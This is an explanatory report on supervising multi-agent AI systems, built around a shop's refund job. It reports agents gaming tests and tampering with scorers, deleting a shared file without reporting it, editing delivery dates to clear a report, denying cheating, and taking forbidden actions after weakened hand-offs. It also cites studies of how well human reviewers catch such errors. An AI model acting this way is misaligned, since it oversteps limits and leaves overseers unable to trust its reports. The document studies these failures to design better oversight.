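The shop faces this risk whenever one agent continues another's full conversation. That could happen if the shop replaces a cheap model with a better one halfway through a job, resumes a saved session, or copies the whole history to a sub-agent. If the conversation contains 30 generous refunds, they may influence the new agent more than the policy at the top does.

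How often this happens in practice is much less clear. The pressure experiment in the trading game relied on one drifted run by one weak model. In a second setting, where agents ordered the queue in an emergency room, most of the newer models recovered fully. The assigned goal there was to put insured patients first, and the pressure was to treat the sickest, so low drift is not always desirable. Above all, the successor received the old record as though it were its own past, which is not how sub-agents work in common tools. *MS-Eval* (2026) reports that Claude Code, Codex and Cursor give each sub-agent an isolated context, with its own prompt and a restricted set of tools.

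Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, compared the two arrangements more directly, with cheating instead of drift. Agents wrote programs for problems with one faulty test that only forbidden code could pass. Some agents first saw a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted. Of those that continued in the same conversation, 70% cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rate was 39%, close to the 32%. Starting sub-agents afresh therefore seems to protect well against inherited habits, at least for this kind of cheating, but a fresh sub-agent knows only what somebody wrote down for it.

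### How limits weaken on the way down

*AppSci-Bench* (2026) had a manager agent build AI applications with the help of sub-agents. In 29 of 292 builds (9.9%), the manager had a detail about the required input format but never passed it on. In one build, meant to review contracts, the manager left out the name of the field that held the document. The coding sub-agent guessed three other names, and the finished program never read the contract. Among the compliance-review builds, where most of these losses occurred, those with a lost detail scored 0.18 on average and the rest 0.44. The 29 builds exclude cases in which the manager never obtained the detail or the sub-agent received it but got it wrong, which the benchmark counts separately. They also exclude cases in which the manager passed the detail on too late, so 9.9% is a minimum.

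A limit can also reach the next agent but no longer restrict what that agent does. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of this loss so far. In each of 1,296 trials, a reviewing agent correctly identified an obstacle, such as missing approval to send a document outside the company. A second agent wrote the hand-off, and a third, which could not see the original policy, chose an action.

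When software passed along an obstacle, such as a missing approval, unchanged, it survived in every trial and no agent took a forbidden action. When the hand-off went through several rounds of shortening, 97.2% of trials produced text that no longer presented the obstacle as a reason to stop, and 31.9% ended in a forbidden action. Hand-offs that left the missing approval for the next agent to resolve weakened the obstacle less often (76.7%) but led to more forbidden actions (60.8%). In one example, the hand-off described the approval as a formality to complete later, and the last agent noted that it was missing but asked to send the document anyway.

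Sun and colleagues repaired damaged hand-offs by restoring four facts: that the action must stop, what has to happen first, who can settle it, and what to do in the meantime. The rate of forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. In a related comparison, restoring the stop label alone was enough, while restoring only the missing condition left the rate at 73.4%. The agents evidently did not infer "don't send" from "approval is missing", partly because the last agent had instructions to proceed despite mere caveats. The tasks were also synthetic, with a short list of possible actions, so rates in real deployments should differ.

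The researchers also left the damaged hand-off unchanged and told the last agent to check for authorisation, which cut forbidden actions to 1.6%. A check at the execution layer can therefore prevent the harm, but it leaves the faulty notes in place for the next agent that reads them. At the shop, a clerk who blocks the double refunds saves the money, but the list of 12 customers is still missing from the hand-off.

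*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the *p*ⁿ formula to the loss of the original intent over longer chains. If each agent preserves 97% of the intent, a figure assumed for illustration, a chain of five loses about 14% of it. In tests by Sun and colleagues, even light summaries weakened a quarter of the obstacles, although none of those summaries led to a forbidden action.

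### Does the agent follow the plan?

A manager who has approved a plan wants to know that the agent is following it. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examines 21,120 runs in which four models repaired real software bugs under eight plan settings. The standard plan had four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code, and validate the patch.

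Their measure of plan compliance combines three fractions:

- Coverage is the share of the planned phases that appear in the run at all.
- Order is the largest number of planned phases that first appear in the planned sequence, divided by the number of planned phases.
- Fidelity is the number of planned phases divided by the number of different phases in the plan and the run together, so one unplanned kind of activity on top of four planned ones gives 4/5.

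The score is their geometric mean, (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3). Suppose an agent finds the code, patches it and submits without testing anything. Coverage is 2/4, order is 2/4 because the two remaining phases are in sequence, and fidelity is 1 because the agent did nothing unplanned. The score is (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3) ≈ 0.63. The measure penalizes skipping a phase fairly heavily because it lowers both coverage and order.

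The score does not take the goal into account. A refund agent that finds orders by the wrong date, calculates the refunds, pays them and writes to the customers gets a perfect 1. If the agent noticed the wrong date after the calculation and stopped, it would get 0.63.

Compliance and success tended to go together, but the link was statistically significant for only two of the four models. With GPT-5 mini, the failed runs were slightly more compliant, probably because it skipped the reproduction phase on easy bugs and kept closer to the plan on hard ones. Liu and colleagues recommend using compliance as a warning signal, not a target to maximise.

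Removing the plan lowered the success rate of every model. The drop was small for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, which mostly followed the standard process without being told to. Without a plan, the two DeepSeek models often just found the code and patched it. The agents solved some bugs only without a plan, typically because the plan had made them write a reproduction test that was incorrect, and they kept changing their patch to satisfy it.

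When Liu and colleagues deleted the reproduction phase from the plan, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small reproduced bugs less consistently and solved fewer of them than they had with no plan. The results for DeepSeek-R1 exaggerate the effect, since in 349 cases it failed by writing malformed tool calls. The manager should still take the finding seriously, because approving a plan with no step for checking earlier compensation may discourage an agent that would otherwise have checked.

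In the last setting, the software repeated the plan every five steps. Success rates rose for all four models, and the reminders kept agents from straying into irrelevant code. Compliance clearly improved only for DeepSeek-V3, so the benefit may have come mostly from keeping the task in view. Reminders are therefore a simple defence against drift, but they don't correct a misreading. If the plan contained the wrong date, the software would repeat that date every five steps.

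### How often agents settle for passing the test

Models differ far more in how often they cheat. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that Gray Swan ran each variant five times and counted as cheating tampering with the scorer, crossing forbidden boundaries, and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. In one scenario, an agent supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file another team was using and did not report the deletion. The figures for Claude and Grok below come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

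| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

With a range this wide, the choice of model may matter more than any checkpoint the manager could add. The percentages won't apply to her refunds, though, and the models might not rank in the same order. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen a teammate's accepted cheat. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found that models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more on harder variants. A model that behaves well on 200 routine refunds could still take a shortcut when the bank keeps rejecting a refund.

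How people describe success also matters. Vaid told some agents, in one extra sentence, that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When there was no teammate's work to copy, 30 of 68 agents cheated with that sentence and 4 of 68 cheated without it. The instructions forbade the cheat in both cases.

Catching a cheat did not stop it from spreading. In another of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the shared record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw it there went on to cheat. So a reviewer who rejects work should probably also remove it from wherever other agents will read it. Asking an agent whether it cheated is not a dependable substitute for a review. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute caught all five models it tested cheating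 on cyber tasks, and most would not admit it when asked.

Taking away the opportunity to cheat works better. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, simple changes to the environment cut cheating by 87.7%, from about 6.5% to 0.8%, and the agents completed just as many tasks. The shop could similarly deny the payment sub-agent permission to edit delivery dates.

### What to send with each sub-task

Each hand-off should include the purpose, the limits, a test of success, and when to ask for guidance. For the sub-agent that applies the refund rules, the hand-off might read as follows.

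| Part of the hand-off | Text for the refund sub-agent |
|---|---|
| Purpose | We are compensating customers who waited more than two days longer than we promised, once each. |
| Limits | "Promised" means the firm date set at shipping. STOP: do not approve a refund for anyone on the attached service-desk list. Only the service desk can lift this. Until it does, put the order aside. |
| Test of success | Every approved refund shows the firm date, the arrival date, the order price and 10% of that price. An order you could not settle belongs on a separate list and does not count as a failure. |
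| When to ask | Ask if an order has no firm date, if the policy and the data disagree, or if you cannot pass the test honestly. |

The limits follow the repair that worked for Sun and colleagues: they state an explicit stop, name the person who can lift it, and give the sub-agent something it may do in the meantime. The test gives the sub-agent an honest way to finish when an order is awkward, which Vaid's agents lacked if they treated acceptance as the aim. The line about purpose gives the sub-agent something to compare its instructions with. A sub-agent told that the refunds are for people who waited too long can flag the problem when the data shows a parcel that came on time. Armies include a purpose in their orders for much the same reason, but this line has less direct evidence than the others because none of these experiments added only a purpose.

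Some conditions for asking for help should apply even when the agent hasn't noticed that it is in trouble. After 12 actions on a delegated task, *ScopeAct* (2026), a system for operating phone apps, interrupts the agent that taps the screen, and the supervising agent decides how to continue. When the planned steps run out, the supervisor compares the state of the phone with the user's original instruction and delegates more work if something is missing. This second check is useful because it doesn't rely on the summaries written along the way.

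Software should copy the limits into each hand-off word for word, because a model could weaken a requirement each time it rewrites one. But copying passes the planner's mistakes, such as "late means later than the checkout estimate", to every sub-agent. The shop should therefore also attach the manager's own request and the refund policy, so that a sub-agent can see both dates and has a chance to notice which one the policy means.

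## Find out what reviewers catch at the plan and at the steps

A careful hand-off reduces the number of errors that reach the manager, but the rest get through unless she notices them. Few experiments have measured how often people notice errors in a plan or in a single action. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues observed in 2026 that relatively few evaluations of agents cover human oversight.

### Reviewing the plan, the steps, both or neither

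*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) compared the two layers directly. Each of its 248 participants, recruited online, worked through six everyday errands in a simulated environment with an agent that ran on GPT-3.5. The agent wrote a plan with numbered steps, and the software then turned each main step into one action, such as a currency trade or a hotel booking.

About 60 people could edit the plan before work began by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps. Another 60 or so could not edit the plan but saw each action before it ran, and could approve it, ask for a different one, or fill in an action by hand. A third group could do both, and a fourth could do neither. Everyone earned a small bonus for each good plan and each correct result.

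The table gives the share of runs that ended with the right result. Harmless extras, such as an unnecessary flight search, did not count against a run.

| Errand | What was wrong | Neither | Steps only | Plan only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Plan puts two trades in one step | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Card repayment | Plan never looks up the full card number | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
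| TV repair | Plan has a needless last step | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| Alarm | Nothing | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Flights | Nothing | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Trip to Japan | Plan is right, but the agent tends to pick the wrong itinerary | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| Average | | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.56 |

On average, people who could review both the plan and the steps did about as well as people who could review neither, and He and colleagues found no consistent significant advantage for any arrangement. But review did affect results on individual tasks, helping on some and hurting on others.

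In the currency errand, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars. The plan listed both trades under one main step, so the software made the first trade and never got to the second. Splitting the step would have fixed this. Only 10% to 13% of people with access to the plan succeeded, or roughly 14 of 121, and nobody without access did. The tutorial had explained that each step should contain one action.

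The alarm errand shows the opposite effect. The agent's plan was correct, and with no human involvement it worked 95% of the time. When people could edit the plan but not the steps, success fell to 75%. The edits caused the drop, since success was 94% when He and colleagues excluded the cases in which editing had lowered the quality of the plan.

For the trip to Japan, the agent usually chose an itinerary that did not match the request. People who reviewed the steps could choose another, and success rose from 6% to 23%. Access to the plan did not help because the plan had nothing to fix.

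He and colleagues conclude that involvement in the steps brings more consistent benefits than involvement in the plan. That conclusion depends a good deal on the trip errand. Without that errand, step review on its own would have lowered the average score from 0.63 to 0.59. The evidence is better for people who could edit the plan. Those who also reviewed the steps did better on five of the six errands and averaged 0.56 instead of 0.47. This may be partly because they could repair what their own edits had broken, but that can't be the whole reason, because they still averaged 0.58 against 0.50 when the plans that editing had made worse are left out.

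The harm to good plans matters as much as the repairs to faulty ones. Reviewers with access to the plan alone gained 10 percentage points on the currency errand and lost 20 on the alarm. If all work resembled those two errands, plan editing would help overall only if more than two-thirds of the plans were faulty. A different mix of work would give a different threshold, but the manager should expect one whenever a reviewer can change things. As her agent improves, a growing share of her changes will be to plans that were already right.

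### Plans that look fine

He and colleagues also asked all participants whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. Among those who could not edit the plans, between 80% and 89% trusted the currency plan, which failed every time, and between 79% and 97% trusted the card and repair plans.

Reviewers had some reason to trust the card plan, unlike the currency plan, because the agent completed the card errand 78% of the time without help. An agent can sometimes make up for a gap in its plan, so a reviewer who rejects every imperfect plan will stop a lot of work that would have gone well.

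The researchers suspect that the plans were too plausible. They were neatly numbered and mentioned nearly everything the user had asked for, and one participant admitted to mostly leaving them alone because "they looked fine". People with more experience of automatic assistants were slightly worse at telling correct results from wrong ones (a correlation of −0.20).

The experiment doesn't show whether the manager in the refund job would catch a plan that counts from the checkout estimate, because none of the faulty plans misread the goal. Each one divided the work badly, left out a lookup or added a pointless step. These are mostly faults of the intermediate layer that happened to be visible in a written plan. The manager does have an advantage over the participants, because she wrote the policy herself, while they were running errands that somebody else had invented, with pretend money.

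The agent is also badly out of date. Even with a top-rated plan, it got the wrong result in 235 of 717 cases, and in nearly half of those it failed to produce a valid action at some step. Current agents seldom fail this way, so the success rates in the table no longer reflect what agents can do. The findings about human reviewers should stay relevant longer. If anything, errors are probably harder to spot now, because they are rarer and the text around them is better written.

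### A chance to intervene is not a detection

A checkpoint protects against errors only if the reviewer notices and corrects them. The detection rate, *d*, is the share of real errors that the reviewer notices, and *r* is the share of noticed errors that the reviewer then corrects. The checkpoint removes a fraction *d* × *r* of the errors that reach it, so it removes very few if either rate is close to zero.

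In the currency errand, *r* was zero for people who saw only the steps. They could replace a proposed action but could not add the trade that the plan had left out, so even someone who noticed the omission would have failed. In the trip errand, they could choose another itinerary, but about three-quarters of the runs still ended with the wrong result.

Of the 124 people who could review steps, 114 changed at least one action, and together they filled in actions by hand 445 times, yet the average success rate barely changed. Frequent interventions in a log therefore prove that reviewers are busy, but not that they are catching errors.

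The first of three small studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues shows even more clearly that noticing an error is different from fixing it. Twelve employees of a large technology company used Magentic-UI, the Microsoft prototype with the plan screen and action guards, for several jobs at once. One job was to calculate how much a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The final answer was wrong in 10 of 12 attempts. The most common fault, which occurred six times, was that the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three users noticed this, but none of them arrived at the right answer.

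Other participants noticed something odd and let it go. One saw that the agent was not on the aquarium's official website, remarked that this defeated the point, and decided to trust it anyway. Another, on a different task, got five of the six expected recipes and thought that was "probably good enough". People adjust their standards as they work, so researchers score some errors as missed when the reviewer accepted a result that was good enough for the purpose. The manager may be able to accept imperfect wording in an email, but she can't be that lenient about refunds.

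### How a summary affects its reader

Agents usually summarize what they did because nobody wants to read every action. The participants in the aquarium study found the full record wordy and repetitive, and several checked it only when something in the final answer seemed unlikely. A summary can also be false. One user who was ordering a pizza with extras read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, but the cart held only two.

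For their next study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made three kinds of summary by hand and asked 12 people, eight of whom had taken part before, to judge whether the agent's answers were correct. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A short text described the answer and how the agent had reached it, with links to screenshots. A specification listed what a correct answer had to satisfy, followed by the assumptions the agent had made.

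| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Text with links | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

People could still check the full record, but the flowchart seems to have made them feel they didn't need to. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's approach was sensible. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable." A flowchart of the refund job would look just as sensible, with the wrong date hidden inside its first box.

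The ranking of the three designs is less certain than the table suggests. Each design was tested on different questions, two with wrong answers and one with a right answer, so the flowchart may have had the harder ones. People also took longer with the specification and went back to the full record more often. Some found it confusing to see a list of conditions separated from what the agent had done. Even so, the explanations people gave for their mistakes fit the idea that a tidy account of the process encourages acceptance.

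The researchers then built an interface around the specification, linked it to the full record, and tested it against a copy of the original screen. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers from an agent running on GPT-5, four with each screen. Half the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use the web to check.

They judged 72.9% of answers correctly with the old screen and 77.1% with the new one. The errors they caught took them an average of 271 seconds to find with the old screen and 230 with the new one. That gain in speed is uncertain because there were so few people, and the 95% confidence interval includes no gain.

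The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with both the old screen and the new one, so the new screen let just as many errors through. Accuracy improved only because people accepted two correct answers that they had rejected with the old screen.

Participants did become more confident with the new screen. On a scale of 1 to 7, average certainty with the old screen was 3.6 for people who missed an error and 3.5 for people who caught one, so their confidence did not indicate whether they were right. With the new screen, the averages rose to 4.8 for a miss and 4.2 for a catch, so people were now somewhat surer when they were wrong than when they were right.

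One likely cause is the row of green ticks. The researchers marked each requirement according to the agent's own account, so reviewers saw a tick even when the agent had wrongly reported a requirement as met. A refund screen built this way would put a tick beside "parcel arrived more than two days late" for every customer on the list. Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and to miss errors elsewhere.

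In the experiment by He and colleagues, by contrast, people who could edit the plan were less confident in it than people who simply received it, and the same was true of the steps. Those who could edit also reported a heavier mental load. Since the success rates hardly differed, confidence was a poor guide to the results in both experiments. The manager therefore has to measure how many errors she catches, rather than rely on her confidence, to know whether a new screen has made her a better reviewer.

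### Pilots who had to give consent

Aviation researchers studied advance approval, which they called "management by consent", long before language-model agents existed. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descents while receiving instructions from air traffic control. Every descent contained a conflict that should have made the pilot refuse or step in.

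Some of the conflicts lay in the instruction itself. Olson and Sarter (1999) call this a goal conflict in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, an earlier account of what seems to be the same experiment. Their example is a clearance to descend to an altitude above the aircraft's current one. In an implementation conflict, the instruction is acceptable but the automation carries it out badly, doing less than the pilot expects, more, or something different.

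The pilots often failed to detect the conflicts, especially when they were short of time, and so consented to actions they should have stopped. They did particularly badly with implementation conflicts, and worst when the automation did more than they expected.

*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) offers an explanation for why pilots miss extra actions by the automation. Pilots in highly automated cockpits no longer scan all their instruments. They look at the indications that would confirm what they expect, and those still look right when the automation takes an extra action. On some aircraft, for example, choosing a different runway in the flight computer also deletes the altitude limits the crew entered for the descent. Pilots who aren't expecting this don't check whether the limits are still there.

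Reviewers can also miss an error when they look in the right place. Olson cites a simulator study in which nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page with the necessary information still missed the error, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers. Someone reviewing a spreadsheet of 200 refunds could miss an error for much the same reason.

The payment sub-agent that changed delivery dates to clear its report also did more than anyone asked, and a check of names and amounts would miss this. To catch it, the manager would need to see every record the agent had changed, including those unrelated to payments.

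The pilots' results are easier to reconcile with He and colleagues' finding that participants got more out of reviewing steps than plans if reviewers notice errors mainly by comparing what they see with something they already have in mind. In the trip errand, people could compare the itinerary the agent had picked with the user's request. The pilots' hardest cases showed no such mismatch. Goal conflicts are also only a rough counterpart to errors in an agent's plan, since the faulty instruction came from a controller on the ground. The aviation results therefore don't establish that people review plans better than steps, but they make it risky to assume that a person who sees each action will notice what is wrong with it.

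Entering an instruction by hand can serve as a check. Olson describes a simulator study from 1999 in which software loaded controllers' clearances straight into the aircraft's systems. Pilots who used it knew less about the current state of the aircraft and were less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to a higher altitude. When the aircraft climbed, some reacted late or started troubleshooting the autopilot, which they presumed was faulty. They noticed the climb but could not find its cause because they did not know their own altitude. Similarly, a manager who sees only that this month's refunds are too high might start by questioning the 10% calculation.

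*Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (Olson, 1999), a dissertation, reports that pilots with high trust in air traffic control detected fewer conflicts, as one might expect, but that detection was also poor among pilots with low trust in the automation. Perhaps general suspicion doesn't help people who don't know where to look. In any case, telling reviewers to be more sceptical of the agent is unlikely to help.

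### Does handing over more work make people worse reviewers?

When an agent plans, divides the work and acts, its supervisor has little to do until something goes wrong. Human-factors researchers have long worried that people in this position lose track of what the machine is doing, and a meta-analysis of 18 experiments supports this concern. More automation generally improved results while the machine worked, but made people worse at taking over when it failed. The loss was greatest when the machine went beyond analysing information to choosing the action, as agents do.

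Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that this finding applies to skilled work. Only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and the results of those four were mixed. With more automation, airline pilots did better in routine operation, one military group did worse, and another military group and air traffic controllers showed no difference. Of the four, only the controller experiment measured how well people took over after a failure, and it found no effect of the degree of automation. In Jamieson and Skraaning's own experiment, licensed nuclear plant operators in a full-scale simulator had a better grasp of what was happening in the plant when more was automated.

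Four or five experiments with professionals are too few to show that expertise removes the problem, but enough to make the students' results a poor basis for predicting what a professional will do. Taking over after a breakdown also differs from reviewing, because a breakdown is fairly obvious, while an agent that has misread a date keeps paying refunds with no sign of an error.

The manager resembles the nuclear operators more than the students, because she knows her policy, her customers and roughly what a normal month of refunds looks like. That should help her most with errors that conflict with what she knows, such as an £850 refund on an £85 order. But the 757 pilots were also experts, and they consented to actions they should have refused when the display gave them little reason to check more closely. Her knowledge of the delivery policy can help only if the screen shows which date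 the agent used.

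## Decide how much to prescribe, from military experience

The manager would have fewer errors to catch if she decided more in advance. She could write out every step of the refund job, down to the database column, or state the result she wants and let the agent choose the method. Armies have argued about this choice for more than 150 years, and she can learn at least as much from the checkpoints they kept as from the argument.

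### What belongs in an order

Under mission command, a commander gives subordinates the purpose and limits of a task and leaves the method to them. Under detailed command, the commander also prescribes the method and directs the work closely. The French army used detailed command in 1940. Its senior commanders planned and synchronised each movement in what they called "methodical battle". The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019) points out that this approach assumed excellent communications and an equally deliberate enemy. The Germans were much quicker and defeated the Allied armies in 46 days.

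Mission command (*Auftragstaktik* in German) goes back to Prussia, where Helmuth von Moltke became chief of the general staff in 1857. *Initiative Within the Philosophy of Auftragstaktik* (Sonnenberger, 2015) quotes Moltke's instructions of 1869, which advise commanders to order "no more than is absolutely necessary" and not to plan beyond what they can foresee. The higher the commander, the shorter and more general the order should be, and each level below adds the precision it needs. A US Army regulation of 1905 turned this into a rule that an order should settle everything subordinates have no authority to decide for themselves, and nothing else.

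The test also rules out saying too little. The manager can leave out how to search the order database, because the refund sub-agent can work that out. But the sub-agent has no way to know which customers the service desk has paid by hand, so instructions without that list are defective, however much freedom they give. The instructions should also define "promised", because only the manager has the authority to decide whom the shop compensates.

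The most important part of the order is the commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose and intended result. The U.S. Army asks commanders to write it themselves, in a brief paragraph clear enough for soldiers two levels down to remember. If the plan fails, subordinates who know the purpose can look for another way to achieve it, within the limits the intent sets. The two-level rule is a good precedent for attaching the manager's own request to every hand-off.

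### When to tighten control

The U.S. Army lists seven principles behind mission command: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. The first three have to exist before anyone writes an order. Soldiers build competence through training, trust through shared experience, and shared understanding through common doctrine and continued communication. Disciplined initiative means following the plan until it no longer fits the situation, then acting within the commander's intent. Risk acceptance falls mostly to commanders, who have to tolerate honest mistakes.

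Commanders tighten control when these conditions are weak, but also for reasons unrelated to the quality of their people. Several units may have to act at the same moment, the law may be unclear, or a mistake could do too much harm. The right amount of prescription can also change within a single operation. An air assault needs exact timing while the troops fly in and land, but much less once they are fighting on the ground.

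The German advance through the Ardennes in May 1940 shows what happens when subordinates miss a change in how much freedom they have. Large forces had to move through difficult forest on assigned routes and a strict timetable. Some commanders resented the restrictions and made their own arrangements, which risked disrupting the whole column. By the second morning their superior, Ewald von Kleist, was threatening offenders with the death penalty. A few days later, at the river Meuse, the army expected the same officers to show initiative constantly.

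Part of the refund job resembles that march. If the emails go out before the bank has accepted the payments, some customers will read about money they haven't received. The manager should specify that the emails go out only after the bank accepts the payments, but the agent can probably choose the wording.

### The checkpoints that mission command keeps

Commanders can delegate authority but stay responsible for how their subordinates use it, so the U.S. Army expects them to keep checking. Under mission command, they concentrate these checks at a few points.

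One is the back-brief, in which subordinates explain their plan before they act. In April 1864, Ulysses S. Grant told William T. Sherman to break up Joseph Johnston's Confederate army and damage the enemy's resources, but left the method to him ("in your own way"). He also asked to see Sherman's plan as early as possible. Sherman's reply, dated six days later, repeated the aim and added that he would keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or another Union general. That addition was the valuable part because it showed that Sherman had worked out how his campaign served the others.

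The manager can get the same kind of evidence by giving the agent a sample order to decide before work begins. Suppose a parcel arrived three days after the checkout estimate but only one day after the firm date. If the agent would refund this order, it has misread the policy. She would find the mistake in a few seconds, and she could not have found it by reading the four-line plan.

The U.S. Army also describes a lighter arrangement, in which subordinates report what they intend to do and go ahead unless the commander forbids it. This saves the commander time, but silence may just mean that nobody read the message. The arrangement suits work that is easy to undo, such as listing late orders, much better than it suits payments.

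During the operation, units use phase lines on the map as shared reference points to report progress and coordinate their movements. A decision point is a moment when the commander expects to have to choose. At Austerlitz in 1805, Napoleon had given up some high ground as bait and hidden two divisions near it under Marshal Soult, who was impatient to attack. Napoleon held him back until the enemy had moved troops off the heights, asked how long the climb would take, and waited another quarter of an hour before ordering the attack. He followed the fighting on both flanks without directing it. He kept for himself the one decision whose timing affected the whole army, much as the manager might keep the decision to release all 200 payments.

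Commanders list a few facts that subordinates must report at once, without waiting for a phase line. Each fact is tied to a decision the commander may have to make. The U.S. Army keeps the list short so that people remember it, and updates it as the situation changes. Subordinates must also report anything vital that the commander would have listed if anyone had foreseen it.

Agents are poorly suited to that last duty, since those that Wang, Wen and colleagues studied rarely acted on evidence that they had made an error. The manager should therefore list more facts than a commander would and have ordinary software monitor them. A program can easily store a long list and detect problems such as an £850 refund on an £85 order.

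Finally, commanders keep some decisions for themselves. They cannot delegate their own intent, the unit's mission statement, or the list of critical information. Likewise, an agent should not be able to edit the definition of success or the conditions under which it must stop. Armed forces also often require a senior commander's permission to strike certain targets, which is the closest military counterpart to approving a single irreversible action.

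| Military practice | Layer of the agent | Example in the refund job |
|---|---|---|
| Commander's own intent | Strategic | The manager defines a late delivery, and no agent can change the definition |
| Back-brief | Strategic, and at hand-offs in the intermediate layer | The agent decides sample orders before it starts |
| Phase line | Intermediate | The agent reports when the list of late orders is complete |
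| Decision point | Intermediate | The manager releases the payments after comparing the list with the service desk's records |
| Critical information | Any | Software reports an order that has no firm date |
| Withheld authority | Execution | Only a clerk can approve a refund above £50 |

Withholding authority for the final action means a person must approve it, but that person may depend on information that others settled much earlier. During the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) describes press reports that cite US officials and blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir, whose Maven system the US military used in the campaign, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence,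 Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, so the cause remains unsettled. If the reports about old intelligence are right, a careful person at the last step could have approved the strike because the file described the building as it used to be. Someone would have had to check the age of the intelligence earlier, or its date would have had to appear beside the target.

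### When the plan no longer fits

Sonnenberger, a German officer, distinguishes three degrees of initiative. Subordinates may always choose their method within the mission. They may depart from the mission, while staying within the commander's intent, if the situation has changed fundamentally and they have no time or means to ask. To recognise a fundamental change, they ask whether the commander would have given the same order knowing what they know now. If they do depart from the mission, they must report it as soon as they can. In rare cases they may go beyond the intent, for instance when carrying on would destroy the unit for little gain.

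A refund agent can use that question too. Suppose it discovers that the carrier recorded every arrival in one region a day late. The manager would not have ordered refunds based on those dates, so the agent should not continue as planned. It can nearly always reach someone, so it doesn't need to devise a new policy. It should set the affected orders aside, ask about them, and continue with the rest.

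Armies, by contrast, tend to favor acting over asking first. The German regulations of 1906 treated failure to act as worse than choosing the wrong action. When subordinates are unsure whether to ask first or seize a fleeting opportunity, the U.S. Army still advises them to act, provided they stay within the commander's intent. Hesitation in battle gives the enemy time, but a customer who gets a refund on Tuesday instead of Monday loses very little. Telling the refund agent to "show initiative" would encourage it to hurry even though it faces no enemy who could use the delay.

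### What the German and British cases show

Prussia's victories between 1864 and 1871 made mission command famous. Stahel's *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)* recounts how relatively young officers acted on their own and sometimes made up for their superiors' mistakes. Stahel also found that some commanders suppressed initiative, while others had to urge it on reluctant subordinates.

The German army of the Second World War fits the legend even less well. Stahel draws on Marco Sigg's study of three divisions, which were mostly defending on the Eastern Front. Independent action at the lower levels was rare, because radio and the habit of leading from the front let commanders direct their troops closely. A 1944 training document put adherence to orders at 95%. Senior generals, however, often went well beyond their orders or contradicted them, out of ambition, rivalry and overconfidence. The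 planner in a layered agent is in a position equivalent to theirs, and its departures from instructions affect every worker below it.

The First World War offers a clearer reason to delegate. Colonel Fritz von Lossberg found that messages took eight to ten hours to travel between the front line and a division's headquarters during battle, by which time they were useless. According to Sonnenberger, Erich Ludendorff pushed through new defensive rules soon after he took charge of German operations in August 1916. The rules let front-line battalion commanders act without asking first. They could withdraw from the outpost zone, counterattack, and take command of reinforcements, even those led by a higher-ranking officer.

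Accounts of Ludendorff as a centraliser therefore need some care. For the offensives of 1918, the German army gave its infantry wide freedom but kept artillery support under central control. Stahel, however, cites research suggesting that trench warfare reduced the practice of mission command from 1917 onward. Both accounts can be true, since a manual records what headquarters wanted, not necessarily what happened in the trenches. The division between infantry and artillery is a useful model for an agent, because a commander can loosen control over one function while tightening it over another. The shop could let the agent search freely but control every payment.

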